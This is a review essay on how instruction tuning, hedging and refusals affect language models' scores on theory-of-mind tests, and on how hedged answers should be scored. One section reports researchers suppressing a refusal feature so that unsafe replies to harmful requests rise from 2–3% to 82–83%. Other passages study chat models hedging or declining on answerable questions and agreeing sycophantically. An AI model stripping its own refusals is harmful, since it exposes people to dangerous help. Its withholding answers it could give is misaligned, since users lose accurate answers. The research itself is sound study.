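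Even this partial ability developed later than grammar. The 7B model scored above 80% on a grammar test within its first 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false belief items. After pretraining, the smaller models improved somewhat on these items, especially from instruction tuning and direct preference optimization, while the 32B model gained least. True belief scores mostly stayed about the same, but the 32B model's fell clearly, as did the 1B model's on sentences with an action.

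The 32B base model therefore did better than its tuned versions on half of the test. Caution doesn't seem to explain the difference, because even with hedging excluded, the tuned versions more often chose the place where a character would look if he had missed the move, although he had watched it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a model this large may have learned the usual pattern of false belief stories so well that it applies the pattern to stories it doesn't fit.

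### A larger sample and other tests

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 items to 41 open-weight models from five families. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people. In 14 of the models, the probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether the character had seen the object being moved. OLMo 2 13B scored highest, at 74.5%, and its base and instruction-tuned versions both performed at about that level.

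The researchers then examined what predicted a model's accuracy. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with accuracy about 8 percentage points higher, while instruction tuning had no reliable effect. This is consistent with tuning not changing the underlying ability.

Trott and colleagues' result conflicts less with the gains that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found than it first appears. Trott and colleagues used one average score per model, so a gain on false-belief questions and a loss on true-belief questions can cancel out. Their 41 scores also came from quite different model families, which makes a small effect of tuning hard to detect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues analysed individual answers and allowed for differences between families.

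An unfamiliar format could also have lowered the tuned models' scores, since developers train them to answer questions rather than finish sentences. Trott and colleagues tested this on the 21 instruction-tuned models in an appendix. They put each story into the model's own chat format, asked a question such as "Where does David think the wine is?", and began the reply with "David thinks the wine is in the". The model still could not hedge, because the researchers compared only the two places that could come next. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve. Format explains a little of what tuned models fail to show on this test, but changing it doesn't bring them up to human accuracy.

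Tuned models also have a small advantage on a wider range of tests. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets about implied or non-literal meaning. They took the option with the highest average log probability per token as each model's answer, so that long options were not penalized for their length. Tuned models did better than base models (a coefficient of 0.11, with a credible interval of 0.05 to 0.16). The coefficients for model size were larger, at 0.26 for small to medium-sized models and 0.20 for medium-sized to large ones. The tuning coefficient covers both groups of datasets, so it doesn't isolate theory of mind.

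### Deceived customers

The best evidence that tuning can lower scores comes from *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, which compared five base models with their tuned versions. Each question had two lettered options. A model's score was the probability it gave the correct letter divided by the total probability it gave both letters, so a model with no preference would score 0.5.

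The table gives three of the five kinds of question, with the base model's average score followed by the tuned model's.

| Model | Following the story | Understanding a hint | Predicting a deceived customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
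| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.65 → 0.76 | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.41 → 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.66 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.41 → 0.30 |

All five models became better at following the story and worse at predicting what a deceived customer would do. In one story, a herbal tea contains a toxic ingredient that the company leaves off the label, and a woman buys it to help her sleep. The options are that she drinks it regularly or returns it and reports the company. She doesn't know it is toxic, so she will drink it.

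The base models had little social knowledge to lose here, although this pattern fits the idea that tuning damages such knowledge. Four of the five already favoured the wrong option, and the fifth, Llama-2-7B, scored barely above 0.5. Because the score is a share of probability, a model that favours the wrong option scores lower when it becomes more confident, even if its answer stays the same. Preference training is known to make models more confident in their answers to multiple-choice questions.

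The wrong option, reporting a dangerous product, is also the responsible one, so a model tuned to favour careful and honest conduct might give it more probability, whoever the question is about. This would be an effect of preference training other than hedging, and limiting the model to two options would not remove it. Pairs of equally responsible options would test this explanation.

The base models averaged only 0.54 to 0.66 on questions about following the story, such as which room a stethoscope was in at the beginning. These questions require no insight into anyone's mind, so the models evidently had trouble with the lettered format itself, a kind of failure Hu and colleagues call being "wrong for the wrong reasons". Some of the gain on hints could therefore come from learning how to answer this type of question rather than from understanding hints better.

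### Whether tuning helps by rewarding cooperation

The idea that instruction tuning improves theory of mind by rewarding cooperation comes from a 2023 study by Max van Duijn, Bram van Dijk and colleagues, reprinted in the doctoral thesis *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025). The team gave four base models and seven tuned ones tests including false belief stories and strange stories, and compared their scores with those of 73 children aged 7 to 10. No base model's average score across all the tests reached the children's average, while the largest tuned models matched or exceeded it.

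To explain the difference, the team compared instruction tuning to how people learn to communicate. People reward children for considering a listener's perspective and exclude those who never do. Instruction tuning, a term the team uses to include learning from human rankings, likewise rewards replies that suit the person asking. It might therefore strengthen a model's ability to coordinate with another perspective, which theory-of-mind tests draw on.

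The 2023 results can't establish that base models hold social knowledge that tuned models do not show, because the comparison was mostly between unrelated models. GPT-4 was among the tuned models, while the base models included BLOOM and an early GPT-3. Falcon-7B came closest to a matched pair, and its tuned version failed every question about what one character thinks another believes. The models also wrote out their answers, which put the base models at a disadvantage, so the researchers turned questions into sentences to complete and supplied the correct answer before asking for a reason. With this help, three of the four base models did better than the children on the simplest false belief story. The researchers suggested that the format might have hidden the base models' knowledge of non-literal language.

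Kouwenhoven and colleagues, including van Duijn, later tested the idea using completion probabilities. If tuning strengthens perspective-taking, it should help whether or not the character saw the object move. Instruction tuning reduced one of the base models' weaknesses, but the gains were uneven, and the team concluded only that the answer is "nuanced".

The reasoning models are another difficulty for the idea. Their coefficient was more than twice that of the instruction-tuned models, although reasoning training usually rewards correct solutions to problems such as mathematics, which don't involve another person's perspective. This doesn't refute the idea, because most reasoning models have also been instruction-tuned, but it suggests that practice at answering test questions correctly explains some of the improvement.

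The cooperation hypothesis and the hyperconservatism hypothesis can both be true, because tuning could have improved GPT-4's inferences while making it less likely to output them.

### Teaching the ability or drawing it out

When a tuned model does better than its base version, it may have learned something new about people or become better at using what it had already learned from text. The results for OLMo 2 13B favour the second explanation, since its base version did about as well as its tuned versions. A related habit, agreeing with the user's opinion, follows a similar pattern. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the mechanism responsible was already present in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and that tuning had roughly doubled the effect of its strongest parts.

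Researchers have also tried to train theory of mind directly, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. On one set, accuracy rose from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, a test it had not trained on, the model scored 59.2% before training and between 56.9% and 61.8% afterwards, depending on the training set.

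After training on beliefs nested up to three deep ("A thinks that B thinks that C thinks..."), the model scored 94% on questions four deep but only 73% on the simplest ones. Reasoning about nested beliefs should get harder with depth, so the model had probably learned something else.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely cause. In that dataset, the answer is almost always where the object was when the first character named in the question left the scene. Using this rule alone answers 99% of the deepest questions correctly. Four of the eight popular datasets they examined had shortcuts, and models trained on them did worse on other tests.

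They then trained the same Qwen model on datasets without known shortcuts, rewarding correct answers that followed written reasoning. Accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46% to 89%. After training on OpenToM, the model also improved on two datasets it had not trained on, from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. ExploreToM has shortcuts, so the smaller gain on ToMATO is the better measure of how much of the OpenToM improvement carried over, and most of it evidently did not.

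In a more direct test of whether training draws out an existing ability, Zhong and colleagues gave the untrained model each question along with the trained model's written reasoning, with the final answer removed. The untrained model's accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46% to 75%. It could use reasoning that it did not produce on its own, which fits the view that training mainly taught the model when and how to reason. However, a chain of reasoning often comes close to stating the answer, so the untrained model may have had little left to work out.

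A model may need more training to use an inference than to make one. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that a small model was fairly good at inferring what the other side in a negotiation wanted but still negotiated badly. Training it on worked examples that went from the other side's wishes to an action, and then to the likely response, improved its results. Prompting it to follow those steps without the training made its results worse.

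None of these training experiments shows what a base model has learned, because both Zhong et al. and Sarangi and Salam started from a model that was already instruction-tuned.

### The missing comparison on faux pas stories

Most of the evidence comes from false belief stories. Hidden knowledge was least likely there, because the chat models in Strachan's study already answered these stories almost perfectly in their own words. No study found so far compares base and tuned models on faux pas stories. Holl-Etten and colleagues, for example, tested only tuned models. The study with the deceived customers had matched pairs of models and access to Strachan's faux pas items, but excluded those items because both "yes" and "no" were sometimes counted as correct in the human data.

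Completion probabilities could fill the gap. After the curtains story, a researcher could add "When she spoke, Lisa thought the curtains were" and compare "old" with "new". The word "thought" would probably push models towards the mistaken belief, so the score on this story alone would flatter them. A second version, in which Lisa's remark shows that she knows the curtains are new, would correct for this. Let L be the log odds of "old" against "new". The useful measure is then

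D = L(faux pas) − L(knowledge implied)

A lean of the same size in both versions cancels out, so D measures the effect of Lisa's remark. If D were clearly larger in a base model than in its tuned counterpart, tuning would have weakened the inference. If D were equally large in both models and the tuned model still answered "It is unclear" when asked whether Lisa knew, the tuned model would have kept the inference but failed to state it.

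## Outright refusals, and what happens to scores when they are removed

A model that answers "I can't comment on what another person was thinking" loses the point, as it would for a hedged answer, but the cause may be different. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests and try to stop them from claiming to be conscious or to have feelings. If the effects of this training spread too widely, a model might avoid discussing anyone's mind. Researchers can prevent refusals by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed completions. They can also alter the model internally so that it refuses less, then check whether its scores improve.

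A group based mainly at Google tested the instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both as released and after suppressing an internal feature linked to refusal. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) reported the first results in March in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, then published new figures and further experiments in July in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. The suppression clearly worked, raising the share of replies to a set of harmful requests that a safety classifier judged unsafe from 2–3% to 82–83%.

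### Ratings of other minds

The researchers measured mind attribution as well as theory of mind. Mind attribution is saying that a kind of thing, such as a robot or a fish, has a mind. It differs from theory of mind, since someone who believes that no machine has a mind can still tell where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

The team measured mind attribution with questions such as "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the three models' July averages next to ratings from 500 people in the United States.

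| What the questions were about | Models as released | Refusal suppressed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Cars, robots and other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Trees, oceans and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | Not asked |

Every increase was statistically significant except the one for humans (p = 0.30). The models' ratings of their own minds also rose, from 2.17 to 4.77.

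The models behind these averages differed widely. As released, Llama rated chatbots at 5.65, more than twice as high as people did, while both Gemma models rated them below 1. Llama rated animals at 6.23, almost the same as the human average. The shortfall for animals, which Kim and colleagues treat as a worrying side effect of safety training, therefore comes from the two Gemma models.

The finding of no change for humans is also uncertain. Ratings of humans rose in all three models, by 0.36, 1.32 and 0.05 points, but with only three questions about humans, a modest rise is hard to confirm. In March the average rise was 0.74 points, at the edge of significance (p = 0.050). It was still reliably smaller than the rise for other things, so the main contrast holds.

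### Theory-of-mind accuracy

Suppressing refusal barely changed accuracy on theory-of-mind tests. MoToMQA gives the model a story about several people and asks whether a statement such as "Arthur wanted to help Marta" is true. Some statements nest one person's thoughts inside another's several times over. HI-ToM also tests nested beliefs, using stories in which characters move objects and tell each other, sometimes privately, where the objects are. In July, suppressing refusal lowered accuracy on MoToMQA by 1.43 percentage points, from 78.6%, and raised it on HI-ToM by 0.17 points, from 40.5%. Neither change was significant.

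These differences are tiny. The three models each answered MoToMQA's 70 theory-of-mind questions, so −1.43 points is a net loss of three correct answers out of 210. The change on HI-ToM is one answer in 600. But MoToMQA has too few questions to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for its change runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 3.2.

In March, Kim and colleagues reported a gain of 2.38 points on MoToMQA and a loss of 4.17 on HI-ToM, the reverse of the July pattern. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the format. For the main March results, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. According to a note to the July accuracy table, its figures come from the probabilities of the answer options, with no written reasoning, although the July paper's methods section describes written reasoning for these tests. The results without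 written reasoning in the March supplement agree better with July.

| Test | March, with written reasoning | March, without it | July, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.38 | −3.33 | −1.43 |
| HI-ToM | −4.17 | +2.00 | +0.17 |
| SimpleToM (stories like the one about mouldy chips) | +0.75 | +0.33 | Not reported |

None of these changes was significant, and their direction changed with the format, as expected from noise around zero. Individual models varied more. With written reasoning, Llama lost 8.6 points on MoToMQA and Gemma-2-2B gained 10.0, but on a 70-question test these are differences of only six and seven answers.

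The July paper tested a second change, which pushed the models towards saying that they are conscious. It raised mind attribution much further, to 6.95 for chatbots and 7.54 for animals, but lowered accuracy on HI-ToM by 6.83 points (confidence interval 3.5 to 10.1). The abstract says that these shifts occur "without impairing Theory of Mind capabilities", which fits the results of suppressing refusal but not this one. The second change may have disrupted the models more generally, since their accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning also fell by 2.1 points, though not significantly.

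Kim and colleagues report that when they began the project, every model they examined "did suffer in performance on theory of mind tasks" when its claims to be conscious were suppressed. This changed as developers released new models, and the researchers call the change an engineering accomplishment. They don't name the earlier models or say how much accuracy those models lost, so the remark is weak evidence. If it is right, though, restricting what a model says about its own mind can impair its reasoning about other people's minds, depending on how the developer trained it. In that case, the results for Llama-3 and Gemma-2 may not hold for a model from early 2023, such as GPT-4.

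### What tuning changed inside the network

To look for a cause, the researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Researchers can often represent a tendency, such as refusing, as a direction in a network's internal activity and measure the angle between two directions. At 90° the tendencies are unrelated, below 90° they partly align, and above 90° they partly oppose each other.

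Averaged over layers, the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for attributing minds to non-human things were 100° apart in the base model and 110° apart in the tuned model. In the tuned model, saying that a robot is conscious was therefore represented as slightly more like complying with a harmful request. The angle between refusal and theory of mind was 86° in both models. The March paper illustrates the same contrast with a single layer, where the angle between refusal and mind attribution widened from 97° to 122° and the angle between refusal and theory of mind narrowed from 85° to 77°.

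A control experiment suggests that the shift has to do with minds, not just with robots and animals as topics. The team found no significant shift when it asked about physical or functional properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability, instead of consciousness and emotions.

The measurements cover only Llama, because the team didn't have the base versions of the Gemma models. Llama's ratings also changed the least when the researchers suppressed refusal. Its rating for chatbots rose by 0.76 points, compared with 3.79 for Gemma-2-2B. The comparison is between a base model and a fully tuned one, so the shift could come from any part of the tuning, not only the safety training.

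Kim and colleagues also conclude too much about what developers intended. They located the refusal feature using 260 harmful requests. Nearly all were about malicious acts such as cyberattacks, and hardly any treated the AI as having a mind. The team takes this as confirmation that the lower mind attribution is an unintended result of training against malicious use. But the team chose those requests, so they don't show what Meta and Google trained the models on, which may have included direct instruction to deny being conscious.

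### What this means for hedging

Removing caution left theory-of-mind scores unchanged, but there were almost no refusals to remove, so the result is weak evidence about whether caution lowers scores. In March, 99.3% of answers were valid before the suppression and 99.5% after it. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for the theory-of-mind tests, but if it was similar, turning every invalid answer into a correct one would have raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points. In July, the answers came from the probabilities of the listed options, so the model couldn't refuse.

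The same applies to hedged answers. The models were told to reply with "True" or "False", a letter or a location, and none of the tests used faux pas stories. Under these conditions, all three explanations of GPT-4's hedging predict that suppressing refusal would change scores little. If the model makes the correct inference but withholds it out of caution, a forced choice already reveals it. If hedging is a reasonable reply to an open question, it doesn't arise when the model has to pick an option. If the model can't make the inference, suppressing refusal won't enable it to.

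The mind-attribution results are more informative about caution, because the models gave valid answers there too. When asked to rate a robot's consciousness, they gave a low number, which rose when the team suppressed refusal. So a feature linked to refusal can change a model's answers even when the model never visibly refuses, and a high rate of valid answers doesn't rule out this influence. However, the team found no sign of it on the theory-of-mind tests.

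Whether these results could apply to GPT-4's hedges depends on how closely refusing harmful requests is related to caution about facts. The two may overlap inside the network, even though declining to explain how to take over someone's computer seems quite unlike replying that a story doesn't say what Lisa knew. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set had one unsafe request, one that no model could answer because it concerned something like an invented person, and an ordinary version of each. The models they tested included Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two of the three in the Google study.

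Son's team trained a simple classifier to tell unsafe requests from safe ones using a model's internal activity. Without further training, the classifier also told unanswerable requests from answerable ones 80–86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on answerability transferred poorly to safety, at 58–63%. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism that commits the model to refusing, while later layers determine the reason it gives. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found a similar overlap that also extends to ambiguous questions.

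Suppressing refusals of harmful requests may therefore have also weakened the models' caution about facts, which makes the Google experiments somewhat more relevant to hedging than they first appear. But nobody could supply an invented person's phone number, whereas a reader can infer Lisa's ignorance from her remark, and neither study of shared mechanisms tested questions that call for such an inference.

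A more direct experiment would combine the two lines of work by suppressing the refusal feature in an open model that hedges on the faux pas stories, then letting it answer "Did Lisa know?" in its own words. If "It is unclear" changed to "no" for the faux pas stories and "yes" for the versions in which the speaker's remark implies knowledge, the model had inferred the answers but hedged anyway. If it changed to "no" for both, the model had stopped hedging but was answering from a bias. The measurements inside the network would also need to change, because the theory-of-mind direction came from comparing correct answers with incorrect ones, and neither kind hedges. Comparing "No, Lisa didn't know" with "It is unclear" would show whether hedging about a character is related to refusal.

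### Refusals in tests that use pictures

Models that accept images have more occasion to refuse, since a picture often leaves out what a question asks for. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that nobody could answer from the picture alone. InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% of them without special instructions. Telling it to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence raised that rate by 38.9 percentage points, while telling it to refuse only harmful requests raised it by 6.3. The model therefore responded very differently to the two reasons for refusing, even if they share a mechanism. These rates cover only replies that gave no answer at all, because Suresh's team counted hedged answers as attempts.

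Those questions don't test theory of mind. The best-known picture test that does is the Eyes Test, which has 36 photographs of eyes and offers a choice of four words for each. Refusal rates for it are hard to find, though some models evidently decline to answer.

Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, gave GPT-4o this test and a newer one with more varied faces. The model did better than people on upright faces and worse on upside-down ones. Some replies named none of the four words. The paper's example is "I cannot tell what the emotion is from the eyes alone", which is closer to a hedged answer than to a refusal. The researchers coded such replies as missing and replaced a "small number" of runs that contained nothing else. The model could see its earlier replies within a run, which may explain why it gave no answers at all in some runs.

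On the faux pas test, by contrast, Strachan and colleagues had scored non-answers as wrong. The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a model gets 27 of the 36 photographs right and 3 wrong, and declines to answer the other 6. It scores 75% if the missing replies count as errors and 90% if they are left out. If it declines mainly on the hardest photographs, the 90% also overstates its ability. The people in the study clicked one of four buttons, so they couldn't decline. Without the number of missing replies, readers can't tell how much this affected GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o's success has since become a standard reference point, and Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, cite reports that the model has passed the human benchmark on the Eyes Test.

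An earlier study, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues, 2024), dealt with one likely source of refusals before testing began. ChatGPT-4 took the Eyes Test twice and scored 26 and 27 out of 36, about the same as the general population. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard also took a written test of emotional awareness, which normally asks how "you" and another person would each feel in a situation. Since the chatbots "cannot have or report self-emotions", the researchers replaced "you" with "a human". Both chatbots then scored 97 out of 100, far above the human averages of 56 for men and 59 for women. Under the original wording, a model trained to deny having feelings might have lost points for declining to describe its own, however well it understood other people's.

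## How a hedged or refused answer should be scored

Replacing "you" with "a human" kept one habit of chat models from lowering their scores. Researchers can also account for such habits after the test, when they score the replies. Strachan and colleagues marked GPT-4's hedged answers to the belief question as wrong, but in the same study, when a LLaMA2 model gave a reply they could not code, for instance by repeating the question, they generated a new one. They also excluded thirteen people who seemed to have used a language model or whose replies did not answer the questions. These choices are defensible, since a hedged answer, unlike a repeated question, addresses what was asked, but different choices could have produced quite different scores.

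### Rescoring the same replies

Strachan and colleagues rescored their faux pas data under two other rules. One was the original rule for the children's test, which requires correct answers to all four questions, not just the belief question, and so can't raise anyone's score. The GPT models' scores hardly changed, so when they got the belief question right, they nearly always got the other three right too. People's scores fell because a sizeable minority took the opening question to be about blame.

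People and the models ranked in the same order under the four-answer rule. People scored an estimated 27 percentage points higher than GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 13 to 60) and 67 points higher than GPT-3.5, while LLaMA2-70B scored 13 points higher than people. The corresponding gaps for the belief question alone appear to be 40, 80 and 10 points.

The other, more lenient rule gave credit to any reply that treated the speaker's ignorance as a real possibility, such as "They might not have remembered, or they might have". Scores rose only marginally, which seems to suggest that strict scoring of hedged answers was not why the GPT models did poorly.

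All except two of the 349 errors were noncommittal, so the lenient rule must have left most hedged answers without credit. Presumably these were replies like "It is unclear whether Lisa knew". That reply differs little from "She might or might not have known", since both leave open the same two possibilities. If the team had credited both kinds of reply, the two GPT models' combined score would have risen from about 101 out of 450 to 448. The marginal gain therefore depends heavily on which hedged answers the team chose to credit.

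The supplement describes answers that expressed uncertainty as not correct, so it is unclear how the team originally scored replies like "She probably didn't know". Few of the errors can have been such replies, because the lenient rule would have credited all of them.

### Asking for the single likeliest answer

Holl-Etten and colleagues changed the instructions as well as the scoring. They told GPT-4 to choose the single most likely answer, to be precise and to put itself in the characters' shoes. The exact wording for the faux pas test is uncertain, because their sample prompt is for a different test. They ran the faux pas test ten times in English and ten times in German.

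Each story was worth six points, one each for noticing the faux pas, identifying who committed it, explaining why the remark was awkward, explaining why the speaker made it, answering the belief question and describing how the other person felt. A story earned points only if the model noticed the faux pas. The researchers dropped one of the ten stories because replies were missing, which left a maximum of 54 points. GPT-4 averaged 49.6 in English and 49.5 in German, both 92%. GPT-3.5 averaged 45.2 (84%) in English and 43.3 (80%) in German.

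These scores look very different from GPT-4's in the earlier study, but almost everything about the two tests differed.

| | Strachan and colleagues | Holl-Etten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When they tested GPT-4 | April 2023 | November 2023 |
| How they reached it | ChatGPT website | OpenAI's programming interface |
| Stories | Ten from the children's test, five new | Nine from the adult test |
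| Languages | English | English and German |
| Instruction | Questions will follow a short story | Give the single likeliest answer |
| Main score | Belief question | Six questions per story |
| Uncertainty | Hedged answers wrong | Markers counted separately |
| Human comparison | 51 people whom the team tested | 59 people from an earlier study |
| GPT-4's score | At most 45% | 92% |

The 45% figure follows from the error count in the reviews that Nature Human Behaviour published. Holl-Etten and colleagues put GPT-4's score in the earlier study at 60%, which is hard to reconcile with that count unless the 60% figure covers only some of the stories.

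The number of questions alone could account for most of the gap. In English, GPT-4 lost 44 of the 540 points available over ten runs. The belief question came up 90 times (nine stories in ten runs). If every lost point came from that question, GPT-4 answered it correctly only 46 times, or 51%. So its overall score of 92% is compatible with anything from 51% to 100% on the belief question. By the same calculation, done story by story, GPT-3.5 could have missed 63 of its 90 belief questions and still scored 84%.

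The scores on the curtains story are slight evidence that something like this happened. GPT-4 earned exactly 50 of 60 points in both languages, as it would by missing one question in every run. The paper doesn't break the scores down by question, so the lost points may have nothing to do with what Lisa knew. Scores for each question would show whether the instruction made GPT-4 commit to an answer.

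Averaged across runs, GPT-4 used uncertainty markers in 19.4 of its 54 English answers (36%) and 22.5 of its German ones (42%). These averages are more reliable than the paper's percentages for each story, which mix two denominators. GPT-3.5 was less accurate but used markers less often, in 30% of its English answers and 35% of its German ones.

If all of GPT-4's English markers appeared in correct answers, counting those answers as errors would have lowered its score from 92% to 56%. The researchers have no figure for how often people used markers on the faux pas test, but on a test that asks why characters say what they say, people used them in about 6% of answers and GPT-4 in nearly 30%.

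### Other tests that depend on the question

Wording had a similar effect on the hinting test. In *Can a conversational agent pass theory-of-mind tasks?*, Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023) found that GPT-3.5 did poorly on this test under both the original scoring and a revised scale. Adding cues that a character meant to communicate something did not help, but asking specifically about the character's intentions did. An earlier version of the study, *Do conversational agents have a theory of mind?* (2023), concluded that the model could answer questions focused on intentions and beliefs but did not regularly mention them otherwise.

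According to Holl-Etten and colleagues, the more specific question raised GPT-3.5's score from 40–45% to 60–80%. They add that the model usually offered several hypotheses, often including the right one. Such answers are hard to score because crediting any list that contains the right answer rewards listing everything, while accepting only a single answer gives no credit for a correct idea that the model failed to rank first.

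GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than healthy people in Brunet-Gouet and colleagues' second experiment. Strachan's team, however, found that GPT-4 outperformed people on the hinting test. Both teams tested early versions of GPT-4, so differences in questions and scoring may explain much of the disagreement.

In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues (2024) let the models answer twice on one test but not on another. On the first test, the models had to name the emotion a character would feel in each of 58 situations. After the initial reply to each story, the researchers asked for as precise an answer as possible and scored only the new reply. GPT-4 got 38 right, close to the average of about 40 for typically developing adults.

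The other test was an Italian version of the Strange Stories. In one story, a woman tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them, and the test asks whether what she said was true. GPT-3.5 replied that she was trying to persuade him but that "we cannot determine the truth of this statement without more details". The researchers marked this as one of the model's two errors in thirteen stories. If they had asked the model to be more precise, as they did on the emotion test, it might have answered correctly.

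### Four rules for the same replies

Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and hedges on the other 40, while model B gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Let R, H and W be the numbers of right, hedged and wrong answers. The table shows both models' scores under four rules, along with the approximate results from Strachan's study. For the two GPT models together, R is 101, H is 347 and W is 2. People scored around 90% and almost never hedged.

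| Rule | Model A | Model B | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 together | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: R as a share of all answers | 60 | 60 | 22 | 90 |
| Answered items only: R as a share of R + W | 100 | 60 | 98 | 90 |
| Half credit: R + H/2 as a share of all answers | 80 | 60 | 61 | 90 |
| Minus one per error: R − W as a share of all answers | 60 | 20 | 22 | 80 |

The GPT models score below people under three of the scoring rules and above them under the fourth. The replies are the same under all four, so anyone who claims that the models did better or worse than people on this test needs to specify the rule.

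Strict scoring gives A and B the same score, although B makes forty false statements and A makes none. Counting only answered items separates them, but it is easy to exploit, because a model that answers one question correctly and hedges on ninety-nine also scores 100. Anyone who reports this score should therefore also report the share of questions answered, which is 60% for A and 23% for the two GPT models.

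Half credit and the penalty of one point are the same rule on different scales. Since R + H + W equals the number of questions N,

R + H/2 = (N + R − W)/2

and the two rules always rank models in the same order. More generally, deducting c points for an error produces the same ranking as giving a hedged answer c/(1 + c) of a point. That fraction is also the confidence above which answering pays. A grader who gives half credit has thus implicitly decided that a respondent should commit at anything above 50%.

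A random guess on a yes-or-no question earns half a point on average under strict scoring, so giving half credit for a hedge treats the model as if it knew nothing about that question. If model A could have correctly answered all 40 questions on which it hedged, its score of 80 understates its knowledge.

The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gives 60 right answers and 40 hedged ones, while model B gives 70 right and 30 wrong. B leads 70 to 60 under strict scoring, but A leads 80 to 70 if hedged answers get half credit. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does compared with a hedged answer.

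### Stating the penalty in the question

Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT, tell candidates how many points they lose for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such an instruction to existing language-model tests. Their rule deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error when the required confidence is t, so the penalty is 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 90%.

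No single model will be best for every purpose if the test doesn't state a confidence threshold for answering, because a cautious model may suit some purposes and a bold one others. With a stated threshold, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and suggest checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

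The faux pas stories would suit such a check. A researcher could ask "Did Lisa know the curtains were new?" with confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99. A model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to her not knowing should answer "no" at the first three and "I don't know" at the last. If it hedges at 0.5 but chooses "did not know" under the likelihood wording, its hedging doesn't come from weighing the stated penalty for an error. That result is quite possible, because open models have largely failed to adjust their answers to such thresholds.

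Holl-Etten and colleagues asked for the single most likely answer, which works much like setting a threshold of 0.5. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model that follows this instruction has almost no reason to hedge. The resulting score measures what the model can do when asked for its best guess, but not what it would say to a user who simply asks about Lisa.

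Theory-of-mind tests, like many other benchmarks, give no credit for uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such grading and reward models that favour confident answers both encourage models to guess.

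Stated penalties don't resolve every dispute about hedging. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete, since a reply can also leave out a doubtful detail or ask for clarification. Their definition of an error also doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on context outside the prompt. "Did Lisa know?" is partly such a question, because it may call for a best judgement or for what the story establishes. A grader still has to decide what counts as a right answer, even when a stated threshold specifies how much confidence an answer needs.

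### Forcing a choice

A forced choice prevents hedged answers. The researcher tells the model to reply with "yes" or "no", or compares the probabilities it assigns to two fixed completions. Suppose model A has to choose on the 40 questions where it hedged. If it had worked out all the answers, its total would rise from 60 to 100. If it had worked out none of them, it would guess about 20 correctly, and its total would rise to about 80.

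Chance would rarely hide that difference. The number of correct guesses in 40 attempts has a standard deviation of √(40 × ½ × ½), or about 3.2, so a guessing model would usually get between 14 and 26 right. A total well above 86 would be good evidence that A knew more than its free replies showed, unless it was choosing the same answer every time.

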